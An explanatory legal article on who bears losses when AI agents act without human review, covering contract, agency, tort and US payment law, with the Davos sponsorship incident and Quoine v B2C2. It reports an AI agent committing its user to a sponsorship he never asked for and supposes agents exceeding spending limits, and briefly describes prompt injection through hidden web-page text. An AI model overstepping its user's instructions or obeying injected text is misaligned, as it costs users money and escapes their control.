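# Liability for AI agents that book, trade, draft and diagnose without human review

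## What does an AI agent do unreviewed, and who could be liable?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a trading account. It can buy a ticket, place an order or send a document itself, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves the person to act. An action is unreviewed if it takes effect before any person has looked at that particular action.

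When such an action causes a loss, liability law determines who bears it. Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, so lawyers reason mostly from existing rules for employees, professionals, products and contracts, which do not always fit AI agents well.

### One instruction, step by step

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), uses an instruction almost identical to "book the cheapest flight to my conference" to show what changes when software acts. If a language model drafts an email, the user still reads the draft and chooses whether to send it. An AI agent given the flight instruction may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and finalise the booking with no further human input.

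The AI agent starts by planning, breaking a one-sentence request into smaller tasks: find the dates and the city, pick the airports, and work out when the traveller has to arrive. A person would have opened a calendar at this point and might have noticed that the conference starts with a dinner the night before.

The AI agent then searches whatever airlines and travel sites its tools can reach and compares only the results that come back. A human shopper usually has some idea which sites she skipped.

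The agent then chooses a flight. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest fare, which may be non-refundable, or the lowest total once the traveller has paid for a bag and a taxi from a distant airport. Human buyers were shown the fare conditions, though they did not always read them.

Payment used to involve the most deliberate check. The cardholder typed in a number, saw the total and pressed a button, and could stop at any point before that without losing money. The traveller would then open the confirmation email and look at the name and date. An AI agent can handle this step too. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a similar holiday example in which the AI agent downloads the boarding passes and prepares the itinerary. If the agent handles the confirmation, it's possible that nobody reads the ticket until the traveller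 is at the airport.

Yao describes this division of labour as the human controlling the "what" and the AI agent controlling the "how". Most of the legal difficulty lies in the "how". For example, an AI agent told to arrange meetings at Davos committed its user to an expensive sponsorship. The other party may also be using an AI agent. The Law Commission expects a traveller's AI agent to negotiate a room price with a hotel's AI agent, with little or no human oversight of either.

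### How much review is left

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve every action. Four companies showed how this can work in a live flight purchase announced on 12 November 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). An AI agent from Booked AI found a fare, and the user approved the exact booking and amount before payment. A Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction, so the payment would not go through if the two did not match. Any further purchase needed a new approval. This was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a commercial launch.

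A looser arrangement lets the AI agent spend up to a limit, say $200, without asking, so the user reviews only larger purchases. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to write down such authority limits and to build in points where a human must approve. The limit caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes, and every purchase below it goes unreviewed.

Some users check what an AI agent did only afterwards, by reading a card statement or the agent's log. This helps more when the action can still be undone. An airline may allow a cancellation within a short window, but an executed trade is much harder to reverse.

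In the last arrangement, nobody reviews what the agent does. Some travel services already monitor prices, rebook flights and adjust itineraries without direct user involvement, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Takes the Wheel in Travel Planning and Booking*. The idea predates the technology, since the US Congress defined an "electronic agent" in the E-SIGN Act of 2000 as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual at the time of the action", as Baker McKenzie point out.

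### How many people use them

Many people use AI agents, but far fewer let them spend money without approval. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 American adults and found that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). Discomfort ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers. SEON benefits when people worry about fraud, but other surveys have found similar reluctance. One in ten consumers trust AI agents to complete transactions without their approval (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*).

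The gap between using AI and letting it act alone is clearest in travel. In the previous year, 56% of American leisure travellers used AI for at least one trip, up from 43% in late 2025, according to Phocuswright's *Majority of U.S. Travelers Now Use AI for Trips* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots that suggest restaurants. The consultancy Accenture asked nearly 3,000 consumers about AI agents in particular. Nearly nine in ten travellers would accept help with planning, but fewer than a third would let AI make the final booking decision, even if they kept control of the payment. Only 7% would let an AI agent shop and pay on its own, CX Dive reported.

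Businesses have adopted AI agents faster than their customers have. Airbnb's AI resolves nearly 45% of customer inquiries, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine, began completing hotel bookings in the United States with ten partners in August 2026. None of these figures covers trading, legal drafting or diagnosis, where one error can cost far more than a plane ticket.

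### The people around the transaction

The user is the person or firm for whom the AI agent acts, here the consultant. The deployer is the business that uses an AI agent in its own service, such as a travel site, a broker, a law firm or a clinic. The developer built the AI agent or the model it runs on. The bank issued the card or holds the account. The counterparty is on the other side of the deal, here the airline.

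Real transactions involve more parties. In the November demonstration, Booked AI supplied the AI agent, Travelport connected it to the airline's fares, Basis Theory stored the card details so that the agent never had the number, and Mastercard handled the payment credentials. The Law Commission also points to the firms that collect training data, adapt a general model to a particular task or write the surrounding software. Any of them might have caused the error, and they may be in different countries. A counterparty can also refuse to deal with AI agents. United Airlines has banned them from booking for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026).

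An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, make contracts and be sued. It cannot owe a debt, has no money and, as the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz observes, cannot appear in court. Lawyers have proposed changing this, but neither English nor American law has adopted a proposal. A claimant therefore has to find a person or a company behind the software. If no rule makes any of them liable, the result is what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap". The Commission does not assume that every gap needs filling, since plenty of harm that humans cause also goes uncompensated.

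### The routes to a remedy

In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how existing English rules apply to harm that nobody intended, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. They wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. English courts have cited its earlier statements on new technology. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* is a summary by Whittaker, one of the experts who advised the drafters. American law differs in detail but offers much the same routes to liability.

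Contract is usually the simplest route. The claimant must prove an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss, but may not have to prove carelessness. If a developer warrants that its system will reach a certain accuracy and the system falls short, the developer is in breach however careful it was, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. However, the stronger party often writes the terms and may use them to exclude or cap its own liability.

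Agency law covers a representative who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind them. It matters most to a counterparty that wants to hold the user to a deal. The counterparty must show actual authority, meaning power that the principal gave, or apparent authority, meaning power that the counterparty reasonably inferred from what the principal said or did. It can also rely on ratification, where the principal knowingly accepts the benefit afterwards, for instance by flying on a ticket the AI agent booked. These rules fit software imperfectly. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes the leading American summary of the rules as requiring the representative to consent to act, and an AI agent cannot consent in the legal sense.

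A claim in negligence needs no contract, but the claimant must prove more. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of the care a reasonable person would have taken, and so caused a loss that was reasonably foreseeable. Causation can be hard to establish when nobody knows why the AI agent did what it did. Foreseeability is easier to establish than it looks, because English law does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can count. The Law Commission gives the example of a well-tested cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. The makers could argue that the accident was unforeseeable, but their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. Yao accepts that errors by AI agents are foreseeable as a class, but objects that this does not help a court divide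 the blame between a user who gave a vague instruction and a developer whose software filled in the missing details.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong even if the first person was not at fault. An employer, for example, is liable if the claimant proves that an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. In English law nobody is vicariously liable for what an AI agent does, because the wrong must be another person's and the agent is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who used an agent carelessly. Yao proposes that American courts apply the employment rules to AI agents by analogy, including the rule that an employer is not liable for wrongs an employee commits while pursuing their own business instead of the employer's. It is unclear whether courts will accept the analogy.

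In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the maker was. An American claimant might argue that an AI agent was defective because it could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or that the developer gave too little warning of the agent's limits. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software that is not part of a physical product, and it applies only to death, personal injury and damage to property. The European Union has enacted a revised directive that extends strict liability to software and AI, as Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* explains.

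A statute can directly create a claim or shift a loss, and the claimant then has to show that the facts fit its wording. Consumer payment law, for example, limits what account holders lose on a transfer they did not authorise. Other statutes remove a defence. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

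A client or patient can also complain to the body that licenses the lawyer, doctor or adviser. If that body finds that the professional broke its rules, it can impose a reprimand, a fine or the loss of a licence. The victim seldom gets much money this way, but the threat of professional discipline may change behaviour more than the threat of a lawsuit that an insurer will pay for.

### Why lost money is harder to recover than injury

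A wrong ticket or a bad trade can cost someone money, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, which *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines as "a loss of money and nothing else". Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of the subject, illustrates the rule for products with a toaster. Anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, but a buyer whose toaster merely fails to toast has to rely on the contract.

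Farnsworth gives two reasons for restricting liability for financial harm, and he rejects a third, that money matters less than physical injury. First, people who deal with each other can allocate financial risk by contract, and courts should generally leave that bargain alone. Second, financial harm spreads without an obvious limit. When a careless driver's truck destroys a bridge, the restaurant on the far side loses customers, and its suppliers may lose business too. Courts have generally refused to make the driver pay the restaurant.

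Important exceptions let clients sue their professional advisers in tort for lost money, and let other people sue if they reasonably relied on work that the defendant provided for that purpose. English law reaches a similar result by requiring a special relationship, in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. A traveller who has a contract with a travel site but not with the developer of the underlying model will therefore struggle to recover the price of a wrong ticket from the developer in negligence. A patient injured by a wrong diagnosis does not face that obstacle.

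Most victims will first claim against the business they dealt with, because its contract or duty of care is easiest to prove. That business can then try to recover its losses from its own suppliers.

| Task | Typical loss | First person the victim would pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The user pays for a wrong or non-refundable ticket or room | The airline or hotel that took the payment, for a refund; then the deployer |
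| Trading | The client loses money on unsuitable or mistaken trades | The broker or adviser that deployed the AI agent |
| Drafting | The client loses a claim or a contract term, or pays for wasted work | The lawyer or law firm |
| Diagnosis | The patient suffers injury after a missed or wrong diagnosis | The clinic or hospital |

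## Is a person bound by a deal that their AI agent made?

A person is usually bound by a deal that their AI agent made. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by how words and conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side. Failing to read the terms is therefore no defence. English judges have extended this reasoning to machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting the money in. The contract forms even if nobody at the car park knows the driver is there.

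If an AI agent agrees to something its user never wanted, the other party has to show that the agreement counts as the user's own. The user may reply that the agreement was a mistake.

### Contracts that no human has read

American lawmakers addressed transactions without human review before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states, covers transactions in which the acts or records of at least one party "are not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course", in the wording of the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2021). Every state except New York has adopted the model act, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

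Under section 14, two programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of Maine Statutes' *Automated transaction*. A program can also make a contract with a human who does something they were free to refuse, such as clicking a "buy" button, and has reason to know that this will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

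A user therefore cannot escape a booking just because they never saw it. The airline still has to connect the booking to the user. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The airline can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that the booking came through the user's password-protected account. That is good evidence of whose account it was, but weaker evidence that a purchase the user never asked for was the user's act.

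The federal E-SIGN Act also leaves the question of attribution open. Under the Act, a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks that the Act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but that courts still have to decide when attribution is appropriate.

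Under Section 10 of the uniform act, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can undo the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. This would help a traveller who types 11 tickets instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It does little for a traveller whose own AI agent orders 11 tickets, because the traveller made no error in dealing with the website, and the AI agent clicked through any confirmation page. Section 10 leaves such cases to the contract and the general law of mistake.

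### Whose act was it?

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, gives a fuller answer. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers AI as well as older software, and applies both to "deterministic" systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and to systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

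Article 5, like section 14 of the American act, provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 adds a rule for attributing the system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, for instance by accepting the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

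When a traveller's own AI agent books a flight, the booking is clearly attributable to her under these factors. The answer is less clear when a travel site runs the agent, chooses its settings and earns a commission on each booking. The Model Law also leaves open any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

On its own, article 7 would make the user responsible for every unexpected act of their AI agent. Article 8 softens this by preventing the counterparty from relying on an act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Article 8 is optional because UNCITRAL heard objections that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law.

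Suppose a self-employed consultant tells an AI agent to buy one conference ticket and it buys 40. The consultant could not reasonably have expected that, but whether the seller should have realised it was a mistake depends on the seller. The organiser of a small workshop might well wonder why one consultant needs 40 seats, while a large conference that sells group tickets every day would have no reason to. Most mistaken orders look ordinary to the seller, so many users would fail on this second condition.

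Businesses can also settle the matter between themselves, since article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May 2026. A consumer who accepts a website's standard terms is unlikely to get the same chance to negotiate.

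### Can software have authority?

Agency law can also bind the user, but on different grounds. Actual authority includes whatever a sensible representative would infer from the principal's instructions. Someone sent to book a hotel room, for example, can normally accept the hotel's cancellation terms. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager will struggle to disown the orders that person places, because the title can create apparent authority. A representative cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have authority.

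Baker McKenzie applies these ideas to AI agents by asking what permissions, passwords and instructions the user gave the agent, and how the user presented it to the other side. A user may be bound under one kind of authority but not the other. For example, a private instruction to spend no more than $200 limits the agent's actual authority, but it may not protect the user against a seller who didn't know about the limit.

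A person can be bound by a deal their AI agent had no authority to make if they later accept (ratify) it. Keeping the goods may be enough to ratify the deal, but a prompt objection usually prevents ratification. The person generally cannot keep the parts they like and reject the rest.

However, an AI agent cannot consent to represent anyone or take on a representative's duties of loyalty and obedience. On a strict view, it therefore never has authority, and its user cannot ratify its acts because it is not a representative.

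The usual reply is that agency law is unnecessary because the AI agent is the user's instrument, like a pen used to sign a contract. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", and avoids calling their outputs "decisions" for the same reason. The English High Court reached a similar result without agency law in a 2007 case, *Software Solutions Partners*. Insurers had set criteria in software that quoted prices and issued policies to brokers' customers. The court concluded that the policies bound the insurers even if the insurers did not yet know about them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal likewise refused to treat an airline's chatbot as separate from the airline.

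The choice between these theories matters most when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. An employee who goes beyond theirs does not bind the employer, unless the employer made it look as though the employee had authority. Because a tool has no authority to exceed, whatever it does is the user's act, and the user has to rely on mistake, or on something like article 8, to get out of the deal.

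The instrument theory is therefore harsher on users, but a good argument for it is that the user chose the AI agent, connected it to a bank card and set its limits, while the counterparty could do none of those things. The theory is weaker where it compares the agent to a pen, because a pen does not choose between several ways of carrying out an instruction. UNCITRAL did not intend article 7 to displace agency law, and E-SIGN's phrase "legally attributable" is vague enough for American courts to borrow limits from agency law. Those courts may ask whether a purchase was within the user's instructions without calling the software a representative.

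### The Davos sponsorship

The Davos incident is a good test of these theories. Yao recounts it, citing a March 2026 *New York Times* report by Metz. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

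If the organisers had sued for the full 24,000 francs, a court might have applied Swiss law, but the American and international rules show what the two sides would have argued about. Heyneman could not have used being asleep as a defence, since neither section 14 nor E-SIGN requires anyone to review the deal.

Heyneman had a strong argument that the agent lacked actual authority. He asked for a slot or meetings and, on the reported facts, did not ask for a sponsorship. The organisers could answer that sponsorship is a common way to get access to a business event, so asking for access implied permission to pay for it. Yao thinks Heyneman had authorised the search for access but not a major payment, though he accepts that the language of authorisation can support either reading. The size of the sum favours Heyneman, because a human assistant would almost certainly have woken him up before promising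 $31,000.

Apparent authority depends on what the businessman saw. If he knew that he was dealing with software, he needed some sign from Heyneman himself that the software could commit Heyneman to a payment of that size. The software's own assurances would not count. If the messages came from Heyneman's account and read as though Heyneman had written them, the businessman had no reason to think about authority and would have believed that Heyneman had accepted. This is the organisers' best case, and it gets stronger as AI agents get better at writing like their users.

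The organisers would probably have failed to show that Heyneman ratified the deal. He objected once he learned of it, and the money he later paid was for attending, which looks more like a new, smaller bargain than acceptance of the original one. The organisers could have argued that he took the benefit of the arrangement by turning up, but attending an event is much less than sponsoring it.

If the AI agent was only Heyneman's instrument, his position was weaker. He used the system to arrange access to Davos, so article 7 would probably attribute the promise to him, however surprised he was. Under article 8 he could argue that he had no reason to expect a sponsorship, but he would also have to show that the businessman should have realised this. A corporate sponsorship at Davos for 24,000 francs is a plausible purchase, so he would probably have needed further evidence, such as obviously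 automated messages or a profile that did not fit a sponsor.

On these facts, Heyneman would probably not have been bound under the rules on actual authority but would have been under the instrument theory. The result under apparent authority would have depended on the messages. The organisers had a quicker remedy than a lawsuit, because they could refuse him admission to an event he wanted to attend. Someone who has already paid by card faces different questions about disputed payments and cancellation rights.

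### Quoine v B2C2: when both sides are software

Heyneman's AI agent negotiated with a human, but the leading decision on mistake in automated contracts, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), involved software on both sides.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making on it, continually placing buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with. It used software called the Quoter Program, which took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went off because the alert setting was disabled.

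Over the next six days the remaining orders ran down, and by 19 April there were so few that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as at risk of being unable to repay ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the software, had included a fallback price so that it would keep running when there were too few orders. The fallback was to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades around midnight, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned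 about 13.5.

Boonen saw the trades the next morning. At 6.15 he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades that day, even though its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract in two ways. At common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, and the other party must actually have known about it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that the other party ought to have known, but that party must also have acted unconscionably. Both depend on what the other party knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew at midnight that the trades were happening.

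Four of the five judges held that the contracts were formed when one program accepted the other's offer. They also held that what B2C2 knew depended on what its programmer, Boonen, knew, because the software was deterministic and could only do what he had programmed it to do. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the code until the trades were made. If only his knowledge when writing the code counted, a trader could discover an error later, leave the program running to profit from it, and still claim to be innocent.

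The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They found that he was not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had also lowered it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He had not thought about customers with loans and knew nothing about Quoine's error. His email showed only what he realised after the trades.

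The majority also found that Pulsar and Tomita had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their assumption that the exchange would work properly was about the circumstances and not about a term. The two programs had set the price exactly as their designers intended. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The judges refused, because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a final check before a deal, and had not bargained for a right to review the results. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it.

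Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was obvious, since Boonen had given it himself at 6.15 in the morning. Mance objected that, under the majority's test, Quoine could cancel only if Boonen had foreseen the breakdown or believed that every trade at his fallback price must be an error. A court dealing with a human trader would look at the market on the day of the deal, and Mance saw no reason to do otherwise when the traders had used computers.

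Mance agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity, which lets a court protect an innocent third party who has since bought the bitcoin. Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind, because the same thing could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority's rule provides certainty, which matters because high-speed traders resell within moments. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But the rule will rarely help the victim of a malfunction, because few programmers plan around other people's mistakes. Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but it would be much harder to apply to one 20% too high, where a judge could easily end up rewriting a bad bargain. American courts have somewhat more freedom. They can undo a contract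 for a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, provided the mistaken party did not take on the risk.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on the fact that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses, but an AI agent built on a language model can. Nobody wrote code telling Heyneman's AI agent to buy a sponsorship, so a court would have no programmer's reasons to examine. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected this difficulty and thought the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

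Suppose an airline mistakenly lists a $3,000 seat for $30, and an AI agent buys it overnight while the traveller who asked for a cheap flight is asleep. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of this fare and are not parties to the contract. If a court looks only for a human who knew about the error before the purchase, it will find nobody, however obvious the error was.

An AI agent's log might contain the sentence "This fare is probably an error, so book it quickly." If a human assistant had thought that, agency law would normally treat the assistant's knowledge as the traveller's. But an AI agent treated as a tool has no knowledge to pass on, so the traveller would be better off for having used software instead of a person, which is hard to justify.

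Part of the *Quoine* test can still apply. The majority referred to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", and the second description fits a user. A court could ask what the user knew when they wrote the instruction, chose the permissions and left the AI agent running. Someone who tells an AI agent to look for mispriced fares is trying to exploit mistakes, even if they have never written any code. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL discussed a similar rule, under which a person's state of mind would have been determined from the design of the system and the circumstances in which they used it. It left the rule out because legal requirements vary so much, so judges will have to work out which facts matter.

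A test based on the user's knowledge would still not cover the sleeping traveller, who had no plan to exploit anyone. Mance's test would cover the $30 fare, whether the software learned its behaviour or followed written rules, because any reasonable person who saw the fare would suspect an error. Article 8 might cover it too, if the airline's own pricing software produced the fare unexpectedly. But UNCITRAL did not specify when the buyer must have had reason to know, which matters if no human looks at the deal until the next morning. If courts require human knowledge at the moment of contracting, the doctrine of mistake will rarely apply once both sides use AI agents. That seems a good reason to prefer something close to Mance's test, at least for errors as obvious as this one.

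## Who pays when an agent books or buys the wrong thing?

A traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight for 4 March and to spend no more than $600. Overnight, it buys a non-refundable $1,140 ticket for the wrong day. The contract with the airline probably binds her, because the airline would have no reason to think a full-price purchase was a mistake. She may still get her money back, because payment law limits what customers lose on payments they did not authorise. The bank or card issuer has to absorb the rest or recover it from someone else.

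Whether she authorised this payment depends partly on what went wrong. The AI agent may have found nothing under $600 and bought a more expensive ticket anyway. It may have read her "3/4" as 3 April instead of 4 March, found only holiday fares and treated the limit as a preference. Or a fraudster may have hijacked it, either by stealing the card details it held or by hiding instructions in a web page for any visiting AI agent to buy a particular fare (prompt injection).

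### Cancelling with the airline

The easiest remedy is through the airline rather than the bank. US airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, if they book at least a week before departure. The Department of Transportation applies this rule to non-refundable tickets too. If the airline offers cancellation, a traveller who notices the error within 24 hours can get a full refund, whatever caused it.

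The 24-hour rule covers tickets sold by the airline. If the AI agent bought through an online travel agency, the agency's own policy applies. The 24 hours start when the AI agent books, so someone who checks its purchases once a week will usually miss the deadline.

After that, the airline generally owes a refund on a non-refundable ticket only if it cancels or significantly changes the flight. Many airlines will move the passenger to another flight or give her a credit for future travel. This may be the best she can get, but accepting a credit could weaken a later claim against her bank, because the payment rules protect only customers who received no benefit from the payment.

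### Debit cards

If the AI agent paid with a debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rules that implement it, apply. They protect accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so a consultant who pays from a business account is not protected. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

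A large exception is that a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. The exception ends once the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under an official comment, a consumer who gives someone, "such as a family member or co-worker", a card and permission to use it is "fully liable for the transfers" if that person exceeds the permission.

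For example, a father who lends his daughter a debit card for $50 of groceries cannot recover the money from the bank if she spends $500. The bank did not know about the limit, and he chose to trust her. If an AI agent is treated the same way as the daughter, the traveller pays the full $1,140 when the agent ignores her limit. The traveller has an even weaker case over the misread date, since she did ask for a ticket and the agent carried out the request badly.

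The traveller would still lose if she argued that an AI agent is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. An unauthorised transfer requires "a person other than the consumer", so if no such person was involved, she made the payment herself, using a tool. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card details and the exception applies again.

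The customer could argue more narrowly that she never handed over an access device, for instance because a payment company stored her card and the AI agent never saw the number. The bank could reply that the agent could still spend from her account, so she must have given it some means of access.

She is in a much better position if a fraudster stole the card details and used them himself. Another official comment treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The bank might argue that the fraudster obtained the details from her AI agent rather than from her, but that distinction is hard to defend if the agent is only her tool.

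Prompt injection is a harder case because the fraudster never holds the card. The bank could argue that the AI agent made the payment with details the traveller had given it. The traveller could answer that an AI agent under a fraudster's control is the fraudster's tool. That answer is convincing if the hidden text dictated the purchase, but less so if it merely praised one fare above the others, which is close to ordinary advertising.

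### How much the caps are worth

If the payment was unauthorised, the traveller's share is small if they report it promptly. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out three tiers of liability for lost or stolen access devices. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft owes at most $50. A customer who misses that deadline but reports within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised payment owes at most $500. After those 60 days, the customer's liability is unlimited for any further payments that an earlier report would have prevented.

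Suppose the fraudster buys the $1,140 ticket on Monday. The traveller learns of the theft on Tuesday and reports it on Wednesday, so she owes at most $50. If she waits another week, she still owes only $50 for that ticket, because the second tier adds only payments made after the two business days. If he buys another ticket for $700 after those two days but before she reports the theft, and the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped him, she owes $50 for the first ticket and $450 for the second, a total of $500.

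The bank cannot charge a customer more because she was careless. This protection covers even someone who wrote the PIN on the card, so it should also cover someone who trusted an insecure AI agent. The bank must also allow extra time in extenuating circumstances, and the official examples include hospitalisation and extended travel.

The traveller therefore pays $50 if a court treats the case as theft and $1,140 if it finds that the AI agent exceeded its authority. The bank must prove that she authorised the payment, as the Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' own trade body, accepts in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). That burden could matter a great deal after a hijack, when neither side may be able to work out why the AI agent acted as it did.

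After an AI agent makes one bad purchase, the traveller can tell her bank that the agent no longer has authority to pay. This would not recover the $1,140 from the first purchase, but it would give her a much stronger claim over any later one.

### Credit cards

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. However, the cap does not apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is the traveller's main problem, because a seller who receives valid card details in her name has little reason to suspect a $600 limit.

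The traveller can argue that she authorised one kind of purchase and the AI agent made another. State law largely decides questions of authority, so the result could vary by state. But under the official comments on Regulation Z, a cardholder whose family member or co-worker exceeds her permission is liable until she notifies the issuer. The traveller would therefore probably lose where the agent ignored her limit or misread the date.

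The requirement that she received no benefit may also be hard to meet. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case about a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even if a third person had made the purchases, because he had benefited. A traveller who flies on the wrong ticket has clearly benefited too. But the general convenience of having an AI agent would be hard to treat as a benefit from a fraudster's purchase.

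Federal law also lets a cardholder dispute a credit card charge, but not a debit card charge, for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. She can sometimes also refuse to pay the issuer on grounds that she could raise against the seller. For that, she must first try to settle with the seller, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must usually have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address.

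These rights cover a seller's failures, so they do not help the traveller if the airline issued exactly the ticket her AI agent ordered. If the seller was at fault, for example because a travel site planted the hidden text to sell its most expensive fares, she has a complaint against the seller and does not have to rely only on arguments about her AI agent's authority.

### Bank transfers

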